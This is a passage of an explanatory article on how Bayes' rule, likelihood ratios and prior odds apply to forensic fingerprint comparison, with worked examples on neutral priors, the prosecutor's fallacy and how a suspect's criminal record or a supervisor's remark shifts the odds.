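# How background case information changes the odds in a forensic comparison

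## How Bayes' rule describes a forensic comparison

In a forensic feature comparison, an examiner compares a trace from a crime scene with a sample of known origin and judges whether both came from the same source. In the familiar case of fingerprints, the trace is a latent print, an impression of ridged skin that an unknown person left on a surface, often smudged or incomplete. The sample is a reference print, which police take from a suspect. Examiners compare handwriting, fired bullets and bite marks in much the same way, and the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for US judges, covers all of them under one heading.

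Suppose the examiner has also heard the supervisor say that the suspect is obviously the burglar, and has read in the case file about a previous conviction. Neither piece of information comes from the prints. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that determines how far a piece of evidence should change a belief, makes it easier to work out whether this information should change the examiner's conclusion, and by how much. It breaks the conclusion into parts, and information about the suspect should affect the conclusion only through one of those parts.

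### Leaving a print and committing a crime

The examiner weighs the source proposition, that the suspect left the print, against the proposition that someone else did. Neither is a claim about guilt. An innocent customer may have touched the cash register the day before a burglary, and the burglar may have worn gloves.

Some people have gone to prison for crimes they did not commit after leaving fingerprints at the scene. Cole and Schamp (2026), in *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases*, describe Alan Beaman, whose prints were found on a clock radio in the apartment of his former girlfriend, Jennifer Lockmiller. Her killer had strangled her with the radio's cord. The prints were very probably Beaman's, but he said he had often used the radio while they were together, and he was exonerated in 2009. Among 218 US exonerations in which fingerprints played a part, Cole and Schamp found 41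 where an examiner attributed a print to the innocent defendant and no expert ever contradicted the attribution. They judged 33 of those attributions unlikely to be errors, seven possibly wrong and one probably wrong. For the 33, the usual reason was that the defendant had a legitimate reason to have been there. Cole and Schamp worked from case records and did not re-examine the prints, so these counts are rough. Even with a generous allowance for mistakes, a good number of the defendants left the print but did not commit the crime.

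Courts accordingly divide the work between the examiner and the fact-finder, the judge or jury who decides on all the evidence. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), the official guidance for England and Wales, requires experts to be clear whether they are addressing the source of a trace, the activity that put it there, or the offence itself. The fact-finder always decides guilt. The fact-finder also hears the alibi, the witnesses and the suspect's explanation for the print on the register, most of which the examiner does not need.

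### What examiners report

Most American fingerprint examiners give one of three answers, which the Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Latent Print Discipline* (2020) sets for federal examiners. An identification is the examiner's opinion that the two prints came from the same source, and an exclusion is the opinion that they came from different sources. If the prints have too little clear detail for the examiner to reach either opinion, the examiner reports the comparison as inconclusive.

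Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019) set out the main criticism of this format in *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* They argue that "identification" and "exclusion" are opinions about the propositions themselves, while the examiner is competent to assess only the value of the findings. Another problem is that "inconclusive" covers everything from almost an exclusion to almost an identification, so a court that hears it cannot tell which conclusion the ridges better supported.

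Many European laboratories report the value of the findings as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed features are if the suspect is the source than if someone else is. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), the European network of forensic institutes was working to bring this approach to nearly sixty laboratories, and it had been used throughout the Dutch institute since 2010. The Forensic Science Regulator prefers a number wherever the data can support one. When the data are too thin for that, the expert places the findings on a verbal scale, on which a ratio in the hundreds means that the observations are "much more probable" under one proposition than the other, and a ratio in the thousands "very much more probable". The British guidance also allows categorical opinions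 when no reasonable alternative remains.

American courts are still deciding how strong a claim a forensic examiner may make. In *State v. French G. Lee* (2026), a case about five latent prints from a burgled restaurant, the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a hearing on the reliability of fingerprint evidence. According to a law firm's summary, *NJ Supreme Court Orders Reliability Hearing on Fingerprint Evidence*, one possible topic is whether an expert may claim that a print matches one person to the exclusion of all others. The Department of Justice already forbids its own examiners to make that claim.

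### Odds, and the rule that updates them

If the probability that the suspect left the print is 0.2, the probability that someone else did is 0.8. Odds express the same belief as a ratio, the probability of a proposition divided by the probability of the alternative. Here the odds are 0.2 divided by 0.8, which is 0.25, or 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, so 0.25 divided by 1.25 gives 0.2 again.

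The prior odds are the odds on the source proposition before anyone compares the prints, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Write $S$ for the source proposition, $\bar S$ for its rival and $E$ for the features that the examiner observes in the two prints. A vertical bar means "given". Bayes' rule in odds form is then

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(\bar S\mid E)}}_{\text{posterior odds}}=\underbrace{\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid \bar S)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(S)}{P(\bar S)}}_{\text{prior odds}}$$

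Bayes' rule gives $P(S\mid E)=P(E\mid S)\,P(S)/P(E)$. The formula for the rival hypothesis replaces $S$ with $\bar S$. Dividing the first formula by the second cancels $P(E)$, the overall probability of seeing such features, which is hard to estimate.

The likelihood ratio grows with two things examiners already look for, which Ray (2025) calls similarity and rarity in *Likelihood Ratio Model in AFIS*, a talk on fingerprint-search software. Close agreement between the prints makes the features probable if the suspect is the source, which raises the numerator. Unusual features are improbable if a stranger left the print, which lowers the denominator. Two prints that agree only in a common loop have a small ratio, because many other people's fingers would agree just as well.

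### A case with 201 possible sources

Say that 201 people could have left the latent print, that the suspect is one of them, and that before the comparison each is as probable a source as any other (an assumption that needs a defence of its own). The suspect's probability is 1 in 201. The other 200 people share the rest, so the prior odds on the source proposition are 1 to 200, or 0.005. The examiner compares the prints and finds features that are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect is the source than if someone else is. Multiply:

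$$1{,}000\times\frac{1}{200}=5$$

The posterior odds are 5 to 1, which is a probability of 5/6, or about 0.83.

Counting cases gives the same answer and may be easier to trust. In 201,000 investigations of this kind, the suspect would have left the print in 1,000 and somebody else in 200,000. To keep the sums simple, we can assume that the matching features appear every time the suspect is the source and once in 1,000 times otherwise. They would then appear in 1,000 cases where the suspect is the source and 200 where somebody else is. The suspect is the source in five out of six of those 1,200 cases.

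So a strong piece of evidence leaves one chance in six that the print belongs to someone else. The same evidence can be nearly conclusive or nearly worthless, depending on the prior odds. Aitken (2018), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science*, multiplies four prior odds by a ratio of 1,000. The table gives Aitken's figures with the 201-person case among them.

| Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
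|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 10 | 0.09 |
| 1 to 200 (201 possible sources) | 1,000 | 5 to 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 to 100 | 1,000 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |
| 1 to 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 |
| 100 to 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 to 1 | 0.99999 |

The posterior odds can stay low even with a larger likelihood ratio. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives an example with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 and a list of 100,000 guns, each equally likely before the comparison to have fired the shot. The posterior odds on any one gun are only 1 to 10.

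Real fingerprint work rarely produces a ratio as neat as 1,000. The Forensic Science Regulator doubts that a single observation would justify a ratio above 1,000 without a good data set to support it, though several fingerprint features together might. Software that calculates the ratio for a particular print is still being tested. Ray, who works for a company that sells fingerprint systems, tried one method on 207 latent prints, comparing each with its true source and with the most similar wrong finger in a database. With fewer than eight minutiae (the points where ridges end or split), the method could not distinguish the two. With eight to thirteen, it gave the wrong finger a ratio above 1 in 9 to 22 per cent of tests. Those wrong fingers were the hardest available, so the percentages don't indicate ordinary error rates. They are a good reason to treat 1,000 as a value assumed for the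 arithmetic rather than a measurement.

### Whose prior odds?

In the standard account, the examiner supplies the likelihood ratio and the fact-finder supplies the prior odds. The idea is older than the modern literature. Aitken quotes the experts in the Dreyfus case, a French treason affair that centered on a disputed document, who declined to say how probable forgery was. They said they could not know the probability beforehand and could only say how many times greater a given coincidence made the odds. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave forensic science the modern version in 1977, using glass fragments as his example.

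This division departs from Lindley's framework, in which, as *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) presents it, all three terms belong to one person, the decision-maker. A juror who multiplies personal prior odds by the examiner's ratio is mixing two people's beliefs. Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, recommends this mixture but acknowledges an argument by Lund and Iyer that Bayesian reasoning does not justify replacing one's own ratio with someone else's. In their view, the expert should give jurors what they need to form a ratio themselves. The objection seems logically right, but in practice a juror cannot judge the rarity of a ridge pattern unaided, so some reliance on the examiner is hard to avoid.

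### The prosecutor's fallacy

Reading a likelihood ratio of 1,000 as odds of 1,000 to 1 that the suspect left the print is the prosecutor's fallacy, a name that goes back to Thompson and Schumann in 1987. Cuellar explains that treating the ratio as the posterior odds leaves out the prior odds, which implicitly sets them to 1, as though the suspect were as likely as not to have left the print before the comparison. With 201 possible sources, the chance that someone else left the print is 1 in 6, but the fallacy gives about 1 in 1,000.

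Both lawyers and experts commit the prosecutor's fallacy. The National Academies cite *McDaniel v. Brown*, a 2010 decision in which the US Supreme Court noted that the prosecutor and the government's DNA expert had both made this mistake in front of the jury. The Forensic Science Regulator now wants reports to warn that strong support for a proposition does not make it more likely than the alternative.

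The word "identification" raises the same difficulty less obviously. Part of the Department of Justice definition concerns the features: the examiner would not expect to see the same arrangement in a print from a different source. This describes the denominator of the likelihood ratio. But the definition also makes an identification the opinion that the probability of different sources is "so small that it is negligible", which describes the posterior odds. Calculating the posterior odds from the likelihood ratio requires prior odds. In the 201-person case, the features would be a thousand times less probable from another finger, but the probability of a different source would still be 1 in 6, which is not negligible in a criminal trial. An examiner who declares an identification has therefore used some prior odds, whether or not the examiner put a figure on them. The *Interpol review of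 fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* credits Biedermann and colleagues with the point that an identification is a decision that takes into account a prior probability and how serious a wrong answer would be.

That is how the supervisor's remark and the criminal record get a foothold. Write $I$ for background information, which is anything the examiner knows about the case beyond the two prints, and the rule becomes

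$$\frac{P(S\mid E,I)}{P(\bar S\mid E,I)}=\frac{P(E\mid S,I)}{P(E\mid \bar S,I)}\times\frac{P(S\mid I)}{P(\bar S\mid I)}$$

$I$ now appears in both factors on the right. Knowing that the print came off a curved bottle can change how probable the observed ridges are, so that information belongs in the likelihood ratio. A previous conviction does not affect the shape of a ridge, so if it matters at all, it matters through the prior odds. An examiner who has heard about it may no longer be starting from odds of 1 to 200.

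## What a neutral prior is

The prior odds of 1 to 200 in the fingerprint case seem neutral because they treat all 201 possible sources as equally probable. An analyst who starts from even odds, 1 to 1, may call those neutral too, since they favour neither proposition. For a print with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the first prior gives posterior odds of 5 to 1 and the second gives 1,000 to 1. Many forensic scientists think an examiner should use no prior and report only the likelihood ratio.

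| Meaning of "neutral" | Prior odds | What the examiner can report |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every possible source | 1 to 200 | Posterior odds of 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83 |
| Even odds between the two propositions | 1 to 1 | Posterior odds of 1,000 to 1, a probability of 0.999 |
| No prior | None | A likelihood ratio of 1,000 and no posterior odds |

The term "neutral prior" is best reserved for a prior that gives the suspect the same probability as everyone else who could have left the print.

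### Equal probability for every possible source

The argument for equal probability is the principle of indifference: if you know nothing that makes one possibility more probable than another, give them all the same probability. Suppose the suspect is one of $N+1$ people who could have left the print. Each gets a probability of $1/(N+1)$, and the $N$ people other than the suspect share $N/(N+1)$ between them. The prior odds are

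$$\frac{1/(N+1)}{N/(N+1)}=\frac{1}{N}$$

The neutral prior odds are 1 to $N$, where $N$ is the number of candidates other than the suspect. With 200 other people, the odds are 1 to 200. Counting the suspect in $N$ by mistake hardly matters with 201 candidates, but with only two it turns odds of 1 to 1 into 1 to 2.

Indifference can also lead to even odds, if an examiner gives each of the two propositions a probability of 0.5 instead of treating the 201 people as equally probable sources. The principle of indifference does not settle whether to apply it to propositions or to people. With even odds, the other 200 people share the remaining 0.5, or 0.0025 each. The suspect therefore starts out 200 times as probable a source as anyone else, which does not seem neutral.

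Giving every person the same prior probability also expresses an opinion. Biedermann and Hicks (2019), in *Commentary on “Dennis McNevin, Bayesian interpretation of discrete class characteristics”*, respond to a proposal to set priors as one would for a deck of cards, where each card has a 1 in $N$ chance of being drawn. They object that a card game has a known number of cards and a random draw, whereas the police find a suspect through some kind of investigation. They cite the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that a belief in equal probabilities is as specific as any other belief, and the philosopher Colin Howson, who called a uniform prior "just as informative as any other, or as misinformative".

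Treating all 201 people as equally probable assumes that the cashier is no more likely to have touched the cash register than a customer who came in once. A more modest defence of equal probability is that it is a simple convention that anyone can check and replace with something better.

### The island problem

Even if everyone on the list gets the same probability, somebody has to decide who is on it. The island problem, a well-known puzzle, shows how much depends on this decision. Slooten and Meester (2017), in *Forensic identification*, trace interest in the puzzle to *People v. Collins*, a Californian criminal case of the 1960s. The prosecution estimated that only one couple in twelve million would match the eyewitness descriptions, and the jury convicted the accused couple. The conviction was later overturned because of the faulty statistics.

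In the puzzle, one of the $N+1$ inhabitants of an island has committed a crime. The criminal has a certain trait, and each inhabitant has it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Someone tests an inhabitant picked at random, who turns out to have the trait. The prior odds that this person is the criminal are $1/N$ and the likelihood ratio is $1/p$, so

$$\text{posterior odds}=\frac{1}{p}\times\frac{1}{N}=\frac{1}{Np},\qquad \text{posterior probability}=\frac{1}{1+Np}$$

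The second formula is 1 divided by the number of people we expect to have the trait. The criminal has it, and on average so do $Np$ of the other inhabitants, so we expect $1+Np$ people with the trait, and the suspect is one of them. In the fingerprint case, the trait is having a finger that would produce the observed features, so $p$ is 1 in 1,000 and $N$ is 200. That makes $1+Np$ equal to 1.2, and 1 divided by 1.2 is 0.83, as before.

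The same fingerprint comparison, with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, gives different posterior odds depending on how many people could have left the print. If the cash register stands behind a counter that only the shop's 21 employees can reach, the prior odds are 1 to 20 and the posterior odds are 50 to 1, a probability of 0.98. If it stands beside the door and 2,001 people have passed within reach since anyone last wiped it, the prior odds are 1 to 2,000 and the posterior odds are 1 to 2, a probability of 0.33.

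Choosing between 21, 201 and 2,001 requires knowing where the register stood, how busy the shop was and when someone last cleaned the surface, which an examiner can't learn by looking at the prints. So the odds of 1 to 200 already include some background information, even though they look like the odds before any. They are a prior only in relation to what the examiner learns next.

Leaving people off the list is also a strong claim, because it gives them a prior probability of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise. Brümmer and de Villiers (2018), in *What is the 'relevant population' in Bayesian forensic inference?*, treat the list as a probability distribution over people, so that some candidates can count for more than others. They also insist that everyone make the same background assumptions under both propositions. If the prosecution calculates its probability for one population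 and the defence for another, the ratio of the two is meaningless.

Lawyers could exploit the room for argument over which population to use. Biedermann and Hicks point out that the defence could always propose the whole world. Fibres, glass and handwriting commonly produce likelihood ratios of a few hundred at most, so such evidence would seem useless against eight billion possible sources. But its likelihood ratio would be the same, and it would still raise the odds by that factor.

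### Even odds in paternity tests

The best-known use of even odds is in DNA tests of paternity. *The role of prior probability in forensic assessments* (Thompson, Vuille and colleagues, 2013) describes how analysts compare the probability of the child's DNA profile if the accused man is the father with its probability if some other man is. Some report only this likelihood ratio, called the paternity index. But analysts often also assume prior odds of 1 to 1, which turns a ratio of one million into a "probability of paternity" of 0.999999.

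Analysts commonly start from a prior probability of 0.5 in civil paternity cases, but American courts have generally not let them do so in criminal trials, such as when the prosecution uses paternity to prove rape or incest. Most commentators think that 0.5 is far too high to be consistent with the presumption of innocence. Thompson and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a default prior ignores the facts of the case. In their example, an infertile cosmonaut who was in space when the child was conceived gets the same 0.5 as any other man.

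Assuming even prior odds does less harm in paternity testing than elsewhere because the likelihood ratios are so large. With a ratio of one million, prior odds of 1 to 200 would still give a probability of paternity of 0.9998. With the fingerprint's ratio of 1,000, starting from even odds gives the same answer as the prosecutor's fallacy.

### Other starting points

Examiners might not start from any of these priors. An experienced examiner could go by past cases instead. If 20 per cent of past comparisons ended in a match, the probability that the next suspect is the source might seem to be 0.2, which is odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The formula uses the odds, not the probability. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 turns these odds into 250 to 1, fifty times the odds that the neutral prior would give.

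More experience may not correct this prior, because the 20 per cent is the share of comparisons in which the examiner *declared* a match, and examiners seldom learn whether they were right. Any mistaken matches raise the prior for the next case. Experiments have also tested whether the frequency of matches affects examiners' judgement.

Other examiners may simply trust the police. If an examiner believes that detectives bring in the right person eight times out of ten, the prior odds are 4 to 1 and the posterior odds 4,000 to 1. That is a strong belief, as Slooten and Meester's mathematics shows. When the choice of suspect depends on who the criminal is, they multiply the odds by an extra factor, which is how many times more likely this person is to become the suspect if guilty than if someone else is guilty. To turn odds of 1 to 200 into 4 to 1, the factor has to be 800. Detectives might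 sometimes have evidence that strong, such as clear video of the suspect at the register. But the high odds would then come from the video, which the court will want to see for itself.

### Whether examiners should be neutral

The main objection to a neutral prior is that it can discard useful information. In *Reply*, a letter defending their review of research on bias in forensic decisions, Curley and colleagues point out that ignoring priors or assuming equal ones can lead to base-rate neglect, the well-documented error of disregarding how common something is in general when judging a particular case. Psychologists class this error as a cognitive bias, so a neutral prior meant to prevent bias could introduce another.

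Using a neutral prior can lead to substantial error. Suppose it has been verified that the suspect left the print in 20 per cent of the cases that police send to a laboratory. The correct posterior odds for the example print would then be 250 to 1. An examiner who insisted on the neutral prior would report 5 to 1 and expect to be wrong one time in six, when the true figure was one in 251.

The usual reply is that someone other than the examiner should use the base rate. Biedermann and Hicks write that "prior odds are simply not the business of the forensic scientist". Thompson and colleagues explain why. A sensible prior depends on all the other evidence, much of which is not scientific, and an examiner is no better than anyone else at judging an alibi. Jurors receive instructions about what to presume, and the rules of evidence often shield them from material that the law wants them to disregard,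 but examiners have neither safeguard. The same evidence could also count twice, once in the laboratory and once in court.

This reply to the base-rate objection is convincing when the examiner reports only a likelihood ratio, because the fact-finder can still use the base rate. It is much weaker when the examiner declares an identification, since that conclusion requires a prior, and an equal prior may be badly wrong. The ratio alone is not enough to decide a case, however. According to *Bayesian reasoning and the prior in court*, no one can reach a decision without a prior, yet attempts to express it as a number generally fail.

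Thompson and colleagues allow one exception, for experts who are themselves the fact-finders. A coroner determining how someone died should consider everything, including the prior probability of suicide or homicide. But if the coroner later testifies at a murder trial, the jury is the fact-finder, and the original objections apply again.

### Who can put a number on the prior

Mackor (2025), in *Bayesian modelling of criminal cases as a whole*, describes a 2015 ruling in which the Court of Appeal in The Hague declined to rely on an expert's Bayesian analysis of an entire case, partly because experts disagreed about how to determine the prior probabilities. Mackor accepts Bayes' rule but thinks that an expert who chooses the hypotheses, the priors and the weight of every piece of evidence is doing the judge's job. Criminal cases often lack reliable statistics for the prior, so the estimate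 has to be subjective, and forensic experts leave it to the court. Mackor quotes one who told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that the Dutch forensic institute never has access to all the information in a case.

Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026) agree in *In defence of subjectivity* that the prior belongs to the court and that experts should supply only the likelihood ratio, but they don't think a lack of statistics is much of an obstacle. Following de Finetti, they hold that a probability is always someone's degree of belief given what that person knows, and that statistics are only part of what a person can know. Even a solid base rate needs judgement. If local residents commit 80 per cent of the burglaries in a district, a judge still has to decide whether this figure applies to a suspect arrested at a train station.

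A judge who gives a claim a probability of 10 per cent considers it as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls and 90 white ones. Bozza and colleagues suggest that a prior of about 1 in 100 might be reasonable for a burglary suspect whom police found 500 metres away soon after the crime and who had no alibi. The prior would be much lower if the only link to the suspect came from a search of a national DNA database. Stating the figure lets the parties challenge it, which they cannot do with an unstated hunch.

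Bozza and colleagues also recommend repeating the calculation with different priors to see whether the conclusion changes. They say that very strong evidence will lead to the same conclusion whether the prior odds are 1 to 2, 1 to 1,000 or 1 to 1,000,000. But for the running print, the posterior odds would be 500 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 1,000 respectively. Even a likelihood ratio of a million would only raise the lowest of those priors to even odds. Repeating the calculation is still useful because it shows when the conclusion depends on the prior.

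The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Mackor accepts that subjective probabilities need not be irrational. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian decision theory can guide legal factfinding*, objects instead that Mackor never tells the judge what the prior should be. In one of Günther's examples, the judge convicts above a probability of 0.9. A prior of 0.13 leads to a final probability of 0.91, and a prior of 0.12 leads to 0.84, so one percentage point in the prior decides the case. Günther also rejects priors based on the number of possible perpetrators, because judges could choose different groups to count, and some groups might give a prior high enough to convict on its own.

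Günther proposes deriving the prior of guilt from the standard of proof. If, for illustration, a judge needs a probability of 0.91 to convict someone of murder and 0.57 to convict someone of shoplifting, the priors would be 0.09 and 0.43. This is odd, because a harsher punishment is a good reason to demand more evidence but has no bearing on whether the defendant did it. Such a prior is a rule for protecting defendants, and it would be of no use to an examiner trying to determine who left a print.

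In *What goes around comes around*, Spaić (2026) applies Mackor's objection to judges, arguing that if the choice of priors and other inputs is too contestable for an expert, it is no less contestable when a judge makes it. That is true, but the law appoints judges and juries, not fingerprint examiners, to make contestable decisions about the facts.

A minority of forensic statisticians would let examiners report posterior odds. The examiner would multiply the neutral prior by the likelihood ratio and give the result to the fact-finder. They argue that a rational examiner will arrive at posterior odds anyway. Reporting these odds makes the prior visible, whereas reporting an "identification" does not. But Biedermann and Hicks note that posterior odds are unsuitable for evaluating several items of evidence together, which a court would have to do if there were a second print.

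Suppose that a second latent print lies beside the first, clearly from the same hand, and that its features have a likelihood ratio of 10 whatever the first print looks like. The two ratios multiply to 10,000, so prior odds of 1 to 200 give posterior odds of 50 to 1. An examiner who reported posterior odds for each print separately would give 5 to 1 for the first and 1 to 20 for the second. A juror who multiplied these would count the prior odds twice, get 1 to 4, and conclude that the suspect probably had not left the prints.

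## How learning a fact about the suspect changes the prior odds

Suppose the examiner starts from the neutral prior odds of 1 to 200, then reads in the case file that the suspect has a criminal record. Under Bayes' rule, the record is evidence like any other. If people who leave prints like this one have records more often than the other candidates do, the odds should rise by an amount that depends on how much more often. The calculation is simple, but the examiner seldom knows how common records are in either group.

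### The three terms

The examiner now has two pieces of evidence, the features $E$ and the background information $I$. Bayes' rule for both together is

$$\frac{P(S\mid E,I)}{P(\bar S\mid E,I)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(\bar S)}\times\frac{P(E,I\mid S)}{P(E,I\mid \bar S)}$$

Here $P(E,I\mid S)$ is the probability that the suspect has a record and the prints also show these features, if the suspect is the source. The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first, so

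$$P(E,I\mid S)=P(I\mid S)\times P(E\mid S,I)$$

The same holds with $\bar S$ in place of $S$. Substituting both into Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(S\mid E,I)}{P(\bar S\mid E,I)}=\underbrace{\frac{P(S)}{P(\bar S)}}_{\text{prior odds}}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(I\mid S)}{P(I\mid \bar S)}}_{\text{background information}}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(E\mid S,I)}{P(E\mid \bar S,I)}}_{\text{features}}$$

The middle term is the proportion of true sources for whom the fact holds, divided by the proportion of other candidates for whom it holds. If 40 per cent of true sources have a criminal record and 10 per cent of the other candidates do, the middle term is 0.4 divided by 0.1, or 4.

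The last term stays at 1,000, because a conviction does not alter the ridges on anybody's fingers. Information like this is task-irrelevant, and the National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the Department of Justice, wanted examiners to leave a suspect's record to police, prosecutors and jurors. An examiner who uses it anyway gets

$$\frac{1}{200}\times 4\times 1{,}000=20$$

The posterior odds are 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95. Without the record they were 5 to 1, or 0.83.

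Counting cases in the 201,000 imaginary investigations gives the same answer. The suspect left the print in 1,000 of them, and 400 of those suspects have a record. Somebody else left it in the other 200,000, and 20,000 of those suspects have a record. So among suspects with a record, the odds that the suspect is the source are 400 to 20,000, or 1 to 50, before any comparison. The matching features appear in all 400 cases where the suspect is the source and in 20 of the 20,000 where somebody else is, so the odds after a match are 400 to 20, or 20 to 1.

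These odds of 1 to 50 are the conditioned prior odds, the odds after the examiner has learned the background information but before the comparison. They come from applying Bayes' rule to the record alone:

$$\frac{P(S\mid I)}{P(\bar S\mid I)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(\bar S)}\times\frac{P(I\mid S)}{P(I\mid \bar S)}=\frac{1}{200}\times 4=\frac{1}{50}$$

A clean record also changes the odds. If 40 per cent of true sources have a record, 60 per cent have none, compared with 90 per cent of the other candidates. Dividing 0.6 by 0.9 gives a factor of two thirds, which lowers the prior odds to 1 to 300 and the posterior odds to 3.3 to 1.

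Slooten and Meester derive conditioned odds differently, by dividing the candidates into groups. If the culprit belongs to a group of $n$ people with probability $a$, and nothing else distinguishes the members, the odds on any one of them are $a/(n-a)$. Suppose 20 of the 201 candidates have a record and there is a 40 per cent chance that one of these 20 left the print. Each then has a 2 per cent probability, or odds of 1 to 49. (The small difference from 1 to 50 comes from using whole numbers of people.) Under the neutral prior, the 20 had only about a 10 per cent chance between them.

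### Where to count the record

The likelihood ratio for the suspect's record, which is 4 here, can be combined with the prior odds or with the likelihood ratio for the prints. An examiner who combines it with the prior odds has conditioned prior odds of 1 to 50 and a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for the prints. An examiner who combines it with the likelihood ratio for the prints keeps the neutral prior odds of 1 to 200 and has a likelihood ratio of 4,000 for the prints and the record together. The posterior odds are 20 to 1 either way. *A probabilistic formalization of contextual bias in forensic analysis* (Cuellar, Mauro and Luby, 2021) puts background information in the likelihood ratio. Outside forensic science, *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024), on bridge and baseball, also describes the line between context and evidence as "to some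 extent arbitrary".

Including the record in both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio is an error. Multiplying conditioned prior odds of 1 to 50 by a likelihood ratio of 4,000 gives 80 to 1, which is four times too high. The error is easy to make because both versions of the prior have the same name. Cuellar and colleagues warn that an analyst may confuse $P(S)/P(\bar S)$ with $P(S\mid I)/P(\bar S\mid I)$, yet their formula for the fair prior of 1 to $N$ includes $I$. Read literally, the formula gives the suspect the same odds as everyone else after the analyst has learned about the record, and their likelihood ratio then includes the record again.

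The choice also affects how others read the examiner's report. "A likelihood ratio of 4,000" sounds like a statement about fingerprints alone, so a court that also hears about the conviction will count the conviction twice. Cuellar and colleagues argue that background information can distort the examiner's report even if it gives only a likelihood ratio and no posterior odds. That is true of their likelihood ratio, which includes the conviction. An examiner who calculates only the last term will report 1,000 whatever they believe about people with convictions, as long as that belief does not change what they see in the prints.

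Brümmer and de Villiers suggest stating the background assumptions behind a conclusion, so that anyone who accepts the assumptions and the evidence can also accept the result.

Even a likelihood ratio for the features alone can depend on prior beliefs. Slooten and Meester consider a trait whose frequency in the suspect's group is uncertain. Finding that the culprit has the trait raises the estimate of how common it is in the culprit's group. If the culprit may belong to the suspect's group, an innocent suspect is then more likely to have the trait too. How much more likely depends on the probability that the culprit comes from that group, which is a prior. Slooten and Meester set this probability to 1, which gives a likelihood ratio no larger than the true one. They still think it is dangerous to present the ratio in court without discussing the priors.

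### The supervisor's remark

The examiner has also heard the supervisor say that the suspect is obviously the burglar. How much this should change the odds depends on how often the supervisor says it about people who left the print and how often about people who did not. If the figures are 90 per cent and 60 per cent, the remark multiplies the odds by only 1.5, because the supervisor also accuses most innocent suspects. Taken alone, it would raise the prior odds from 1:200 to about 1:133, and the posterior odds from 5:1 to 7.5:1.

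An examiner who knows about both the record and the remark may want to multiply 4 by 1.5. To see when this is right, write $I_1$ for the record and $I_2$ for the remark. The term for the remark, once the examiner knows about the record, is

$$\frac{P(I_2\mid S,I_1)}{P(I_2\mid \bar S,I_1)}$$

Both probabilities now concern only suspects who have a record. The supervisor may be relying on something separate from the record, such as a witness who saw the suspect near the shop, and would say the same thing whether or not the suspect had a record. In that case, the shares among suspects with a record are still 90 and 60 per cent, the factor is 1.5, and the posterior odds rise from 20:1 to 30:1.

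Suppose that the supervisor has seen only the record, calls 90 per cent of suspects with a record the burglar, and never says it about anyone else. Among suspects with a record, the remark is equally common whether they left the print or not, so the factor is 0.9 divided by 0.9, which is 1. The posterior odds should stay at 20 to 1, and an examiner who raises them to 30 to 1 has counted part of the record twice. The remark should change the odds only for an examiner who had not read the file, who would learn from it that the suspect had a record. The factor would then be 4.

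Most real remarks probably fall between these cases, and the examiner can't place one like "He's obviously the burglar" without asking the supervisor what it is based on.

A fact does not change the odds if it is equally common among true sources and other candidates. If the cash register stood in a hostel for people leaving prison, a criminal record would be as common among the other candidates as among the true sources, so learning that the suspect had one would not change the odds. A supervisor's belief that the suspect is guilty would not change them either if the supervisor thinks every suspect is guilty. How shocking a fact is makes no difference. An examiner might be badly shaken to learn that the suspect once killed someone, but the odds should change only if killers are overrepresented among people who leave prints on cash registers.

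### Moving the prior and getting it wrong

Cuellar and colleagues point out that the examiner's prior odds move away from the fair value of 1 to $N$ as soon as the examiner learns something about the suspect. The new odds can still be correct, although Cuellar and colleagues treat any odds other than 1 to $N$ as incorrect prior beliefs. If the shares of 40 and 10 per cent are accurate, 400 of the 20,400 suspects with a record left the print, so the correct prior odds for such a suspect are 1 to 50.

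An examiner who never opens the file can still give odds that match how often the suspect is the source. The examiner will give odds of 5 to 1 in all 1,200 cases with matching features, and the suspect left the print in 1,000 of them. Reading the file divides those cases into two groups. In 420 cases the suspect has a record, and 400 of these suspects left the print, so the odds are 20 to 1. In the other 780 the suspect has no record, and 600 left the print, so the odds are about 3.3 to 1. These odds are as reliable as 5 to 1 and more specific.

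Contextual bias is usually defined as any influence of task-irrelevant information on an examiner's conclusion, so even applying the correct factor of 4 counts as bias. The word is misleading here, because the examiner has reasoned well. There may still be good reasons to keep the record from the examiner, but bad arithmetic is one of them only if the shares are wrong.

The shares must also describe the same people as the prior. Odds of 1 to 200 treat the suspect as any one of 201 candidates, so 10 per cent must be the share of the other 200 who have a record. If detectives look for people with records, nearly everyone they bring in will have one, guilty or not. An examiner who has already raised the prior because they trust the detectives' choice should not raise it again for the record, because the detectives chose the suspect for that record.

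Using the shares may be unfair even if they are accurate. Levanon (2019), in *'Bad character', tragic errors and deep ignorance*, considers a defendant who is likely to reoffend but gives up crime, and is then falsely convicted because of those odds. In the fingerprint example, 20 of the 420 suspects with a record and matching features did not leave the print. Each of these 20 gets a probability of 0.95 of having left it, rather than 0.83, partly because of crimes for which they have already been punished.

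### The bias factor

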